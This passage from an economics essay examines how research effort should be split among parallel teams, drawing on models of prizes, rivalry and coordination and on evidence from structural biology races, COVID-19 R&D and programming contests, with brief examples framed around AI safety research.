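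The economist Richard Nelson made the best-known case for parallel work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued that the US Air Force should run projects side by side in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when it wanted a large technical advance, could not tell which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject.

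The air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes, it develops a good one when there is one and a poor one otherwise.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
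|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two parallel prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three in parallel is best. But Nelson compared parallel strategies only with a single prototype. Scherer added the last row, in which the air force builds a second or third prototype only if the earlier ones were poor. This costs less than any parallel strategy but takes longer. It beats three in parallel if a month of delay costs less than about $540,000.

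So the choice depends mainly on how much is lost by waiting, and a deadline is an extreme case. In the earlier example, the teams are independent and have a 20% chance each. If an attempt takes a year and costs 5, and a solution is worth 100 before the deadline and nothing afterwards, the best plan is as follows:

| Years left | Teams to fund this year | Chance of success by the deadline | Net value |
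|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 97% | 66 |
| 3 | 3 | 96% | 63 |
| 2 | 4 | 91% | 57 |
| 1 | 7 | 79% | 44 |

If all of this year's teams fail, the planner moves down a row. With three years left, the planner funds three teams in the first year, four in the second if those fail, and seven in the third if those fail too. Scherer found the same pattern when he calculated the cheapest way to spread 60 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods. The best schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. But it was only 3.3% cheaper than running ten attempts in each period, so a planner who cannot expand quickly loses little by keeping the number steady.

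A near deadline is not always a reason to add teams. If a team needs a year and has only six months, its chance of success may fall from 20% to 4%, which is too low to justify even one team.

Planners can also mix the two methods. In Scherer's later calculations, each attempt had a 1% chance of success, and a solution brought benefits every year until year 25. Splitting the attempts between two periods was much more profitable than running them all in the first, while a third and fourth period added little. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies*, a paper in *Management Science*, models another mixture, in which a firm may develop several projects for a time, then concentrate on the leading one, and return to a backup if the leader disappoints. This kind of backup only works if its team can still be brought together, and the people who understood an approach may have moved on if the field let it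 lapse.

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case of parallel research. According to Scherer, the American authorities at first supported five ways of producing the uranium or plutonium for an atomic bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They carried four of them into production.

They were right not to trust their first ranking, as the five methods changed places several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion, which separates the useful form of uranium by passing a gas through barriers, and the centrifuge, which separates it by spinning. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the project cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation.

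The planner's rule would predict this. A bomb was worth far more than $100 million to a country at war, there was no time to try the methods in turn, and the methods relied on different physics, so one could fail without the others failing. But the case also breaks the rule's assumption that a second success is redundant, because two of the methods worked together. The same may be true in AI safety, where two ways of detecting deception are better than one if they miss different lies.

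It is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Scherer thought the famous examples were probably not unusual, but he knew of no systematic evidence on how often organisations use parallel research.

### More teams or larger teams

So far we have assumed that each new team brings its own money. If the budget is fixed, a funder who adds a team must give each team less, which lowers each one's chance of success. Jelassi (1997) studied this trade-off in a thesis, *Adopting the parallel strategy in a R&D project task*, based mainly on work by the operations researcher Yigal Gerchak and colleagues. With a fixed budget, the best number of teams depends on what the funder wants from them. Gerchak and David (2003), in *Budget allocation among R&D teams with interdependent uncertain achievement levels*, considered three aims: the best possible result on average, the highest chance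 that the best team reaches some threshold, and the largest expected number of teams that reach it.

An invented example shows how much these aims can differ. A funder divides 10 units of money equally among teams. Each team's achievement is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean equal to the team's funding, so small achievements are common and very large ones are rare. A team solves the problem if it achieves at least 3.

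| Teams | Average achievement of the best team | Chance that at least one solves the problem | Expected number that solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 74.1% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 79.6% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 79.1% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 76.2% | 1.20 |

A funder should fund one team to get the best result on average, two for the best chance of solving the problem, and three to get as many solutions as possible. If the problem is harder, so that a solution takes an achievement of 6 instead of 3, the chance of solving it is 55% with one team and 51% with two, so a funder who wants it solved should put all the money into one team.

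ESMT Berlin's *Have you placed your bets on the winners?* reports that, among more than 1,400 firms, those that spread their budgets over many projects and cancelled the failing ones innovated more successfully. This finding may not carry over to several teams working on one problem, because a company's projects usually aim at different products, while a second success on the same problem is worth much less than the first.

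A funder can also spend the same money on one large team. Cummings (2018), in *Funding Team Science*, presents a choice between one team of 15 scientists and three teams of five, for $1.5 million either way. If each small team had an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is 49%. To match that, the large team would need to be almost two and a half times as likely to succeed as a single small team. If the small teams shared an approach, as in the deception example, the large team would only need a better than 39% chance to be the better choice.

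In the studies that Cummings reviewed, larger teams published more papers, won more patents and attracted more citations, but also reported more trouble with coordination. None of these studies was an experiment, and most measured team size by counting the authors on published papers, which leaves out teams that published nothing. A funder who wants to estimate p needs to know how many such teams there were. Teams that were doing well may also have attracted extra members, so their size may be a result of their success rather than its cause.

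Without better evidence, the nature of the problem is probably the best guide to how many teams it needs. If everyone agrees on what to do and there is a lot of it, as with building a large set of tests for dangerous capabilities, a bigger team can divide the work. If nobody knows which idea will work, 15 people under one leader may try only one.

### Doing the same work twice

A field sometimes has more teams than good approaches, or more teams than it can divide the problem among. Some teams could then duplicate others' work, using the same method at the same time. By the planner's rule, these teams add little to the chance of finding a solution, but they can be useful in other ways.

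One reason to put a second team on a problem is to insure against delay. Suppose a result is worth 100 if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late, and each team has a 10% chance of being late. A second team cuts the chance of having no result on time from 10% to 1%, which is worth 9. The second team is worth less if both are waiting for the same computers, because one shortage can delay both.

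A second team can also help catch errors. Two teams that follow the same written plan should get the same answer, and if they don't, they can compare what they did while the data and the people are still available. If they agree, the first result the field gets is already replicated. The extra team also gets practice for its next problem.

An extra team can be more useful running a second test of the leading hypothesis than a first test of an unlikely one. Suppose a field is considering a safety method that has a 50% chance of working. Adopting it gains 100 if it works and loses 300 if it doesn't, because people will then trust a system that is unsafe. A test of the method gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

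With one test, the field adopts the method if the result is favourable, and gains 30 on average. With two independent tests, it adopts the method only if both results are favourable, and gains 39 on average, so the second test is worth 9. A first test of a rival method with a 1% chance of working is worth nothing, because a favourable result would raise that chance to only about 8% and the field would still not adopt it. The rival would need about a one-in-three chance of working for testing it to be worth as much as retesting the favourite, even if the field could benefit from both methods.

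The value of a second test depends on how much harm a mistake does. If adopting a useless method lost the field only 100, the field would gain 40 on average whether it ran one test or two, so the second would add nothing. The case for repeating work is therefore strongest for results that people will rely on for safety.

This is a weaker case for repeating the work at the same time. In the example, the second test matters only if the first is favourable, which happens half the time. If a test costs 5, a field that waits for the first result saves 2.5 on average. It should start both tests together only if it expects to lose more than that by waiting.

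A second team that repeats the first team's study exactly will not find a flaw in the method itself, such as a test that the model can recognise as a test. To find that kind of error, the second team has to study the same question with a different method.

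## Why researchers who choose alone crowd some problems and leave others

In the earlier example, a planner would fund seven teams to work on the problem and send the eighth to another. Most fields have no such planner, so each team picks its own problem, usually with its own reward in mind, such as a patent, a job offer or credit for being first.

### How many teams a prize attracts

Take the same problem again, with an independent 20% chance for each team, a solution worth 100 and an opportunity cost of 5. Suppose the first team to succeed collects the whole 100, and all the teams that succeed are equally likely to be first. With n teams, each can expect a prize of

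V(1 − (1 − p)^n) / n

Each team's expected prize is the expected value of all the research divided by the number of teams. Another team will enter as long as its expected prize is at least c.

| Teams | Value added by the last team | Expected prize per team | Value net of opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 44.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 39.3 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 21.5 |
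| 19 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.9 | −1.2 |

Net value is highest, at 44, with seven teams, but 19 enter and it falls to 3.6. The nineteenth team expects a prize of 5.2 but adds only 0.4 in value. The other 4.8 is prize money the 18 teams already at work could have expected to win.

A planner would stop adding teams to a problem when the next one would add less than it costs. Teams choosing for themselves keep joining as long as the average prize covers their costs. On a crowded problem, that prize is much higher than what the last team adds, so more teams join than the planner would choose. Economists call this rent dissipation, because the competitors' costs use up nearly everything there was to gain.

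Too many teams also enter when their attempts are correlated. If the teams share an approach that has a 50% chance of being workable, as in the deception example, nine enter when three would be best, and the net value falls from 24.2 to 4.5. Higher stakes make the crowding worse. If the solution and the prize are both worth 1,000, the planner wants 17 independent teams, but 199 enter.

There can also be too few teams, because the winner rarely collects everything that society gains. If the prize is only 30 of the 100, two teams enter and the net value is 26. A prize of 45 would attract exactly seven. To tell whether a problem is overcrowded, we therefore need to know how the reward compares with the value of the solution, not just that teams are competing. A reliable way to detect deception in AI systems would protect many people who will never pay its inventors, so the reward may be much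 too small. A fashionable safety result, however, can bring more credit than it is worth.

### Prize-seekers choosing between two methods

A prize can also help spread researchers out. Kitcher thought selfish researchers might divide themselves fairly well, since anyone who wants to be first has a reason to avoid a crowd.

His 20 chemists can choose crystallography, whose chance of success has a ceiling of 50%, or model-building, whose ceiling is 30%. Each chemist now wants the prize for herself, so she compares each method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all 20 do crystallography, each has a 2.2% chance of the prize, while a lone model-builder would have 2.9%. Some therefore switch, until there are 16 crystallographers and 4 model-builders. Everyone then has a chance of about 2.5%, and nobody would gain by switching.

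The field then has a 49.8% chance of success, compared with 51.5% if a planner assigns the chemists and 43.2% if everyone uses the better method. Chemists who choose selfishly therefore get about four-fifths of the gain from dividing themselves between methods. The shortfall is worse in small fields. A planner would assign the seventh chemist to model-building, but when chemists seek the prize for themselves, the first 12 all choose crystallography.

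Selfishness works much less well when a method needs a critical mass, because a prize draws people away from a crowd only if one person can do something useful alone. Suppose each method needs 15 people to reach its ceiling. The planner splits the 20 chemists 12 to 8, for a 61.3% chance of success. If all 20 start on crystallography instead, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch to building models would have only a 0.4% chance, so nobody switches and the field's chance of success stays at 50%. The field can even get stuck on the worse method. If all 20 start by building models, each has a 1.5% chance of the prize and a lone crystallographer would have 0.6%, so the field's chance of success stays at 30%.

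### Who joins the race for a big problem

The teams in these examples are all equally able. Bergstrom and colleagues let scientists differ in their scientific capital, and let each of them choose between one big problem and her ordinary work. If a scientist with capital h enters, and everyone in the race has H between them, her expected payoff is

V·h/H − h·x·d/H − F

V is the prize and h/H is her chance of winning it. The expected time to a solution is d/H, where d is the problem's difficulty, and while she waits she gives up ordinary work worth x per unit of capital per unit of time. F is the cost of starting. The first two terms combine to give

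(V − xd)·h/H − F

The race therefore takes ordinary work worth xd on average, however many people join, because a larger group finishes proportionately sooner. Each extra person adds only a starting cost. In the race to decode the cave symbols, d is 5 and x is 1, so V − xd = 20 − 5 = 15. Alice's share of this is 10 and Bob's is 5. Each has a starting cost of 4, so Alice keeps 6 and Bob keeps 1.

Alice and Carol racing without Bob was also an equilibrium, but Bergstrom and colleagues think Alice and Bob are the more likely pair, because Bob and Carol would each lose more by mistakenly departing from that equilibrium. Bob would lose 1 by staying out, and Carol would lose 0.84 by joining. In the other equilibrium, Carol would lose 0.29 by staying out and Bob would lose 0.05 by joining. They prove that, when ordinary work is worth the same to everyone per unit of capital, the scientists who race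 in the equilibrium that passes this test are always those with the most capital. So a big problem takes a field's strongest people away from their other work.

To see whether too many of them enter, rank the scientists from most capital to least and let H_i be the total capital of the top i. Scientist i enters if

(V − xd)/F × h_i/H_i ≥ 1

Let a solution bring society a benefit of B per unit of time from then on, and let r be the rate at which society discounts the future. If society's costs are the same as the scientists', her entry is good for society when

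(B/r − xd)/F × h_i·dr / ((H_i + dr)(H_{i−1} + dr)) ≥ 1

In both conditions, the first factor is how attractive the problem is compared with the cost of starting. The second is how much scientist i matters, which for the scientist is the chance of winning and for society is how much the scientist brings the solution forward. The value for society is always smaller. If r is 0.1, the second factor is 1/3 for Bob and about 1/65 for society.

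So if the problem were equally attractive to society and to the scientists, there could be too many entrants but never too few. There can be too few only when society has more to gain, in proportion to its costs, than the scientists do. Suppose r is 0.1. If the decoded symbols are worth less than about 27 per unit of time, Bob should stay out, but he enters. Between 27 and 61, Alice and Bob are the right pair. Above 61, Carol should join them, and she doesn't. (Without discounting, the two thresholds are 24 and 57.)

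The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's capital and how hard the problem is. It also includes only one big problem, so it cannot show how people spread across several.

### Why the most rewarding problems go first

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model a field with many problems and a fixed number of researchers, so too many people on one problem means too few on another. This probably describes a specialised field over a year or two better than a model in which anyone can enter.

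The simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance of solving it. If they split up, the total expected value is 1.125. If both work on the better problem, it is 1. But each researcher expects half of that, 0.5, by staying on the better problem and only 0.375 by switching to the other, so both stay. With these chances of success, both researchers choose the better problem whenever it is worth at least 1.5 times as much as the other. A planner maximizing total expected value would put both on it only if it were worth at least three times as much.

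A newcomer's expected prize is nearly always more than she adds, and this distortion arises because the ratio between the two differs across problems. If the ratio were the same on every problem, a fixed number of researchers would still divide correctly. But it usually grows with the number of teams. In the example with 20% chances, a lone team's expected prize equals what it adds, the seventh team's is about twice what it adds, and the nineteenth's is about 14 times what it adds. The most rewarding problems attract the most teams, so prizes mislead researchers most on those problems.

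A second distortion is that researchers can crowd onto the better problem too early. Suppose that problem is worth 3 and the researchers have two periods to work. In a single period, splitting up and crowding together would have the same expected value, 1.5. Over two periods, splitting up first is worth 2.55 and crowding together first is worth 2.50, because the better problem is the more valuable one to have left for the second period. Yet the researchers crowd together, because each expects 1.25 from joining her rival on the better problem and 0.90 from starting on the other. A researcher who leaves the better problem for later has to share the benefit with her rival.

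The loss here is only 2%, but Hopenhayn and Squintani find much larger ones when researchers move between problems many times and each move is costly. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to pay to move. A researcher who joins a crowd makes this happen sooner for all of them, and ignores their costs. If a move costs c, the number of researchers on a problem worth z is

(z − z0)/c

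where z0 is the value of the least valuable problem that anyone works on. In the planner's division, the number also rises with z, but less than half as fast.

If new problems keep arriving, competition leaves too few good ones open. The costs of moving between problems also reduce the net value of the research to no more than it would be if every problem solved were worth as little as the least valuable one. Using a distribution of problem values based on estimates for patents, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that competition achieves 28% of the best possible value in one case, and about 17% when moving costs almost nothing. Lower moving costs do not reduce the waste, because they lead more researchers to crowd onto the same problems. The loss is far smaller when researchers choose once and never move. The best division is then worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one, for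 the family of value distributions Hopenhayn and Squintani tried.

Hopenhayn and Squintani call these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they rest on strong assumptions. One is that a good problem keeps its value until someone works on it. If AI developers need a safety method before they release a certain system, the problem may lose most of its value if left for later, so there is much less reason to hold researchers back. Another is that each new researcher on a problem gets in the others' way or makes it harder for them to switch problems. If new researchers did neither, everyone should work on the best remaining problem and then move to the next, and competing researchers would do that.

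Researchers crowd into problems with high expected returns, so an easy problem of modest value can attract too many people. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a result by Kangooh Lee that a more valuable problem may get too few people if it is also harder. A field could therefore have too many teams on small, quick projects and too few on the central question.

They argue that the waste arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem. A patent gives its holder rights over a solution, but not over the problem itself. An owner who had to pay researchers to work on the problem would stop hiring once another researcher would add less than they were paid.

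### Why rivals choose similar approaches

Rivalry also affects which approaches teams choose once they are working on the same problem. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare two competing teams with a planner who directs both. They fix the number of teams and give the winner the full value of the solution, so neither excess entry nor too small a prize can explain why the teams' choices differ from the planner's. The choices differ because each team wants to be the one that succeeds, and would much rather succeed alone, while society benefits equally whichever team succeeds and gains nothing more if both do.

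They conclude that competing teams choose projects that are too closely correlated. An invented example shows why. Two teams use the same popular approach, which has a 50% chance of working and either works for both or fails for both. Each team therefore has a 25% chance of winning the prize. One team could switch, at no extra cost, to an unusual approach that has an independent 30% chance of working.

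| | Both on the popular approach | One switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution | 50% | 65% |
| Switching team's chance of the prize | 25% | 22.5% |
| Other team's chance of the prize | 25% | 42.5% |

The switch would help the field but hurt the team that makes it, because its rival would gain by becoming the only winner whenever the popular approach works and the unusual one does not. The unusual approach would need a better than one-in-three chance of working for the team to benefit from switching, although any chance would be enough for the field to benefit.

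Dasgupta and Maskin's proof covers only two teams, and the bias may be weaker in a larger field. If ten teams share the popular approach in this example, each has a 5% chance of the prize, and any of them would switch to an unusual approach with a better than one-in-eleven chance of working. So crowding drives some teams to other approaches, as it did with Kitcher's chemists, but the approaches with the lowest odds still get no teams.

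Competition can also make teams take too many risks. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a firm whose project will produce a result of quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project of the same kind or one that ranges from 3 to 6, which has the same average. If the firm with the better result receives the value of that result, the riskier project raises the rival's expected payoff by 0.28 but raises the expected value to society by only 0.22, because the first firm loses the difference. The rival would therefore pay up to 0.28 extra for the riskier project, which is more than society gains from it. This means a field could have too many risky projects even if it has too little variety.

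Even the best set of projects will sometimes produce duplicate discoveries, but Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that there are too many on average.

Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives another reason why researchers pursue too little variety, which applies even when they have no present rivals. Some research will be useful only if circumstances change, such as work on electric cars when petrol was cheap. By the time the change comes, somebody else may have improved on the early work and taken the reward. Researchers therefore favour technologies already in use, where the reward comes at once.

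Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that the alternative comes into use and a 50% chance that somebody improves on the scientist's work before then. Each improvement raises quality by 20%, and her chance of success on each technology is the square root of the share of her time that she gives it. In Acemoglu's simplest model, she would spend about 4% of her time on the alternative, while a planner would have her spend 11%. If later improvement were certain, she would spend none. Acemoglu thinks that researchers with unusual tastes or beliefs partly make up for this shortfall, because they work on neglected technologies even when that is unprofitable. Research on kinds of AI system that nobody has yet built may depend on such people too.

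### When everyone cares only about the outcome

All of these distortions depend on rivalry. Suppose nobody in a field cared who got the credit, and everyone could see what everyone else was doing. Where each team has a 20% chance of success and the prize is 100, seven teams would enter, because an eighth could do more good elsewhere. Kitcher's chemists would settle at 13 to 7. A team on the popular approach would switch to the one with a 30% chance, even if that helped the other team win.

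But people who care only about the outcome can still crowd together if they don't know what the others have chosen. Suppose N people each pick one of N equally valuable problems at random. The chance that nobody picks a particular problem is

(1 − 1/N)^N

With ten people, on average 35% of the problems get nobody, even though there are enough people for all of them. As N grows, this share approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

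Gabrovski (2022), in *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, builds a model of a whole economy on this kind of mistake. Firms pay to enter research and then choose among identical ideas without knowing where their rivals are. If there are θ firms for each idea on average, the share of ideas that nobody tries is e^(−θ). The share of firms whose work duplicates another's is

1 − (1 − e^(−θ))/θ

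The table compares blind choice with what the same number of firms could do if they coordinated.

| Firms per idea | Ideas nobody tries, blind choice | Ideas nobody tries, coordinated | Duplicates, blind choice | Duplicates, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 0% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 68% | 67% |

Not knowing which ideas other firms are trying does the most harm when there are about as many firms as ideas. With far fewer firms, most ideas would go untried even if the firms coordinated, and with far more, nearly every idea gets tried by chance.

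Gabrovski's firms are also rivals, so his model has both causes of duplication. With an average of one firm per idea, an entrant has a 63% chance of getting a patent but only a 37% chance of being the sole inventor. A planner values the entry only if the firm is the sole inventor, but the firm also values a patent it wins over rivals with the same invention, so even firms that could coordinate would choose to race each other for patents.

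*Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2018), an earlier version of the work, estimates how much each cause matters. With the model's parameters set to resemble a real economy, 39% of innovations are duplicates. If firms could coordinate, 31% would still be duplicates, so most of the duplication comes from rivalry. Coordination would nevertheless raise welfare by the equivalent of 13% more consumption. About four-fifths of that gain would come from ideas that nobody had tried, so by this estimate ignorance does harm mainly by leaving ideas untried.

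A planner who could set the number of firms but not choose which ideas they pursue would accept even more duplication, about 52%. The extra firms would often repeat each other's work, but some would pursue ideas that everyone else had missed. A field that cannot coordinate may therefore need more duplication.

These estimates probably overstate the loss for hard research problems. In Gabrovski's main model every attempt succeeds, so a second firm on the same idea adds nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, and that a large field has one team per problem on average. If the teams choose blindly, 37% of the problems still get nobody, but the field solves 18% of all its problems, compared with 20% if every problem has one team. An extra team on a problem is usually still useful, because the others on it usually fail. The loss is larger if teams on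 the same problem tend to fail together.

Problems also differ in value, and even selfless researchers can then crowd the best one if they don't know what others are choosing. Suppose Hopenhayn and Squintani's two researchers face problems worth 2 and 1, care only about the total, and cannot communicate. Each fears that if she takes the lesser problem, the other will too. If they follow the same rule, the best rule is to choose the better problem with a probability of 5/6. Both then end up on it 69% of the time, and the expected total is 1.02. Rivals who both chose the better problem would get a total of 1, and two people who could agree to split up would get 1.125, so the selfless pair recovers only a sixth of the value lost through rivalry.

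By contrast, suppose N rivals can see where the others are working and can easily move among N equally valuable problems. Nobody shares a problem for long, because anyone who does would have a better chance of the prize on an empty one. So widespread neglect of equally good problems suggests that people don't know where others are working or cannot easily move. A persistent crowd on the most rewarding problem can form with or without these obstacles.

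Researchers need to know where others are working now, but they also have to guess where others will go. Suppose ten people are working on one problem when they all learn that an equally valuable one has nobody. If each decides that moving would help and they all move at once, all ten end up on the second problem and nobody is left on the first. They would do better to decide one after another. Even tossing coins would help, because if each moves with a probability of one half, the chance that either problem ends up with nobody is about 0.2%.

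## What studies of real research races found

These models all make assumptions about how much credit the winner takes and how rivals respond to one another. The assumptions are hard to check against real races, because a beaten team often drops its project and publishes nothing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines races in structural biology, where beaten teams leave a record. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

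### How the Protein Data Bank reveals a race

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of these structures. Journals require researchers to upload a structure to it before they publish the paper. The archive keeps the data hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload. It records the dates of deposit and release, and it groups identical or nearly identical molecules.

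Suppose one team deposits a protein's structure in January and releases it in May, while another team deposits the same structure in March. The second team finished before it could have seen the first team's data, so the two were racing, probably without knowing it. The first team to release wins, and the other has been "scooped".

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The races involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or about 5%. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses teams that gave up before they had a structure to deposit.

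### What the losers lost

Losing a race hurt teams less than it does in the models. Scooped teams were 2.6% less likely to publish their projects and nearly 20% less likely to get them into a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, so the loser got about 44% of the pair's citations, whereas in a winner-take-all race it would get none. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers were published, and it shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal.

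The effect on careers was more lasting. Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. The drop in citations was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Reputation also affected how citations were divided between the competing papers. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the two papers' citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

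These comparisons would exaggerate the penalty for losing if the winners were better scientists to begin with. Hill and Stein found that a team's record poorly predicted whether it would win, and they adjusted for observable differences between teams.

Sharing credit this way should make teams less desperate to finish first, but it does little to reduce crowding. In the earlier example, 19 teams entered because each could expect an equal share of a prize of 100. If the first two teams to succeed split that prize 56 to 44, each entrant's expected share is the same as before, so 19 still enter. Crowding could even get worse if the second paper earns credit without reducing the winner's. If every late finisher received 79, a team with a 20% chance of success could expect at least 15.8 however many rivals it had, which is more than its cost of 5.

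But researchers act on their beliefs about races, and those beliefs were too pessimistic. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project that was ready to submit.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

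If the penalty were really 59%, the loser would get only 29% of the pair's citations. A scientist who believes this has more reason to hurry than she would if she knew the actual rewards.

### What racing did to the work

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for signs of that hurry. The archive records how well each structure fits the experimental data and how much detail the data contain, so they could measure a structure's quality separately from its importance. They could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they instead predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using facts that researchers would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

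They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. About 10% of the important structures ended in a race, compared with 6% of the others. Teams also finished the important structures sooner and did lower-quality work on them.

Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could skew the comparison, so Hill and Stein repeated it in several ways. The figures below follow from their estimates. A standard deviation measures how much structures typically differ in quality.

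| Important structures compared with unimportant ones | Months sooner | Standard deviations lower in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for the size of the molecule | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Within one lead researcher's own projects | 1.5 (could be chance) | 0.5 |
| Compared with the same gap in structural-genomics groups | 4.3 | 0.4 |

Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had much less to gain from being first. Their important structures were also about 0.3 standard deviations worse than their unimportant ones, perhaps because important proteins are harder. But they spent longer on the important ones, while other teams spent less time on them. Hill and Stein therefore attribute the additional 0.4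 standard deviations in other teams' gap to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too.

Hill and Stein's direct evidence is weaker. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their structures was almost the same. Hill and Stein explain that teams respond to the rivals they expect, and that whether a rival actually appears is a poor measure of this. That is plausible, but their stronger evidence then depends on using a protein's importance, or whether it comes from humans, as a stand-in for expected competition.

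A survey experiment supports their explanation. Hill and Stein described imaginary projects to 8,237 researchers in structural biology and nine other fields, and randomly varied how much competition each project faced. Researchers who read about strong competition said they would finish sooner, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. The effect on checks was small (a 3.4% fall in the main experiment), and the survey measured only what researchers said they would do.

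### Repairing rushed work

To estimate how much later teams made up for the effects of rushing, Hill and Stein compared the first version of each structure with the best version that anyone later deposited. They estimated that later work closed about 75% of the gap between the original quality and the quality that structural-genomics groups would have achieved. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and the best version took 4.1, while rushing had saved a few months. Some uses had to wait, because about 35% of the structures from competitive teams had less detail than one suggested minimum for designing drugs.

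Improving a structure was also expensive, because it usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Hill and Stein calculated that 13–40% of the structures solved with X-rays repeated earlier ones. At about $120,000 each, these repeats cost $2.3–6.6 billion. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5–8.8 billion.

The lower estimates are more convincing, because the broadest count includes 54,816 repeats, of which only 20,420 improved the quality at all. Even the lower estimates count every improvement as a repair of rushed work, although scientists may have redone some structures because their equipment had got better. Some repeats would also have been worth doing as replications.

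Very little of this cost came from teams doing the same work at the same time. Only 644 of the 54,816 repeats were of structures involved in races, and those 644 would have cost about $77 million. That figure excludes teams that gave up early, so the full cost of simultaneous duplication was higher. Still, more of the waste in this field seems to have come from redoing work that had been done badly.

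Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented some of this. When a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein think this was a sensible point to end the race, because growing the crystal is the uncertain part. Several teams can usefully try to grow one, but after the first succeeds, the others add little. The custom broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures shrank.

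### COVID-19 drugs and vaccines

Competition can also push teams towards quick answers when slower ones would be worth more. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) examined the firms that started work on COVID-19 between January and June 2020, before most of the large government subsidies arrived. Many experts expected vaccines to be more valuable than treatments but harder to develop.

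In the example used to explain the model, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. Society therefore gains 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. Suppose a firm working alone would take a year on average to find the vaccine and six months to find the drug, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If two firms start on the vaccine, neither gains by switching to the drug. If three do, any one of them would gain by switching, even though society would be better off if all three stayed.

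A firm that loses the first race can still enter the second, but it is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it cares more about winning something quickly. Raising the rewards for every COVID-19 product can therefore make the problem worse, because higher rewards attract more firms.

Bryan and colleagues estimated from data on the firms and their projects that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on novel compounds. They then assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions, so that only strategic racing could distort their choices. They write, "Of the 74 percent gap, 10.2 percent remains." This is about a tenth of the gap if taken literally, or about a seventh if they mean 10.2 of the 74 percentage points.

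On either reading, most of the shortage of vaccine projects arose because firms could not capture the full value of a vaccine. Strategic racing was a real but much smaller cause. The main remedy would then be to pay more for vaccines in particular. One policy Bryan and colleagues suggest is for governments to promise in advance to buy a successful product, at a price based on its expected value before any rival product exists.

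The planner's division is a model estimate that depends on how valuable and how difficult vaccines seemed in early 2020. The 74% figure is based on the number of firms, so it doesn't directly measure how much sooner a vaccine would have arrived.

### Software contests

The planner's rule for adding teams assumes that a new team does not affect the others' chances of success. *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani) tested this assumption with data from TopCoder, which ran programming contests for corporate clients. The data covered 645 problems and 9,627 groups of 15 to 20 programmers who competed directly against each other.

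TopCoder assigned programmers to groups almost at random, so a large group did not simply reflect an attractive problem. As a further check, Boudreau and colleagues used the time of day a contest started, which affected how many people took part.

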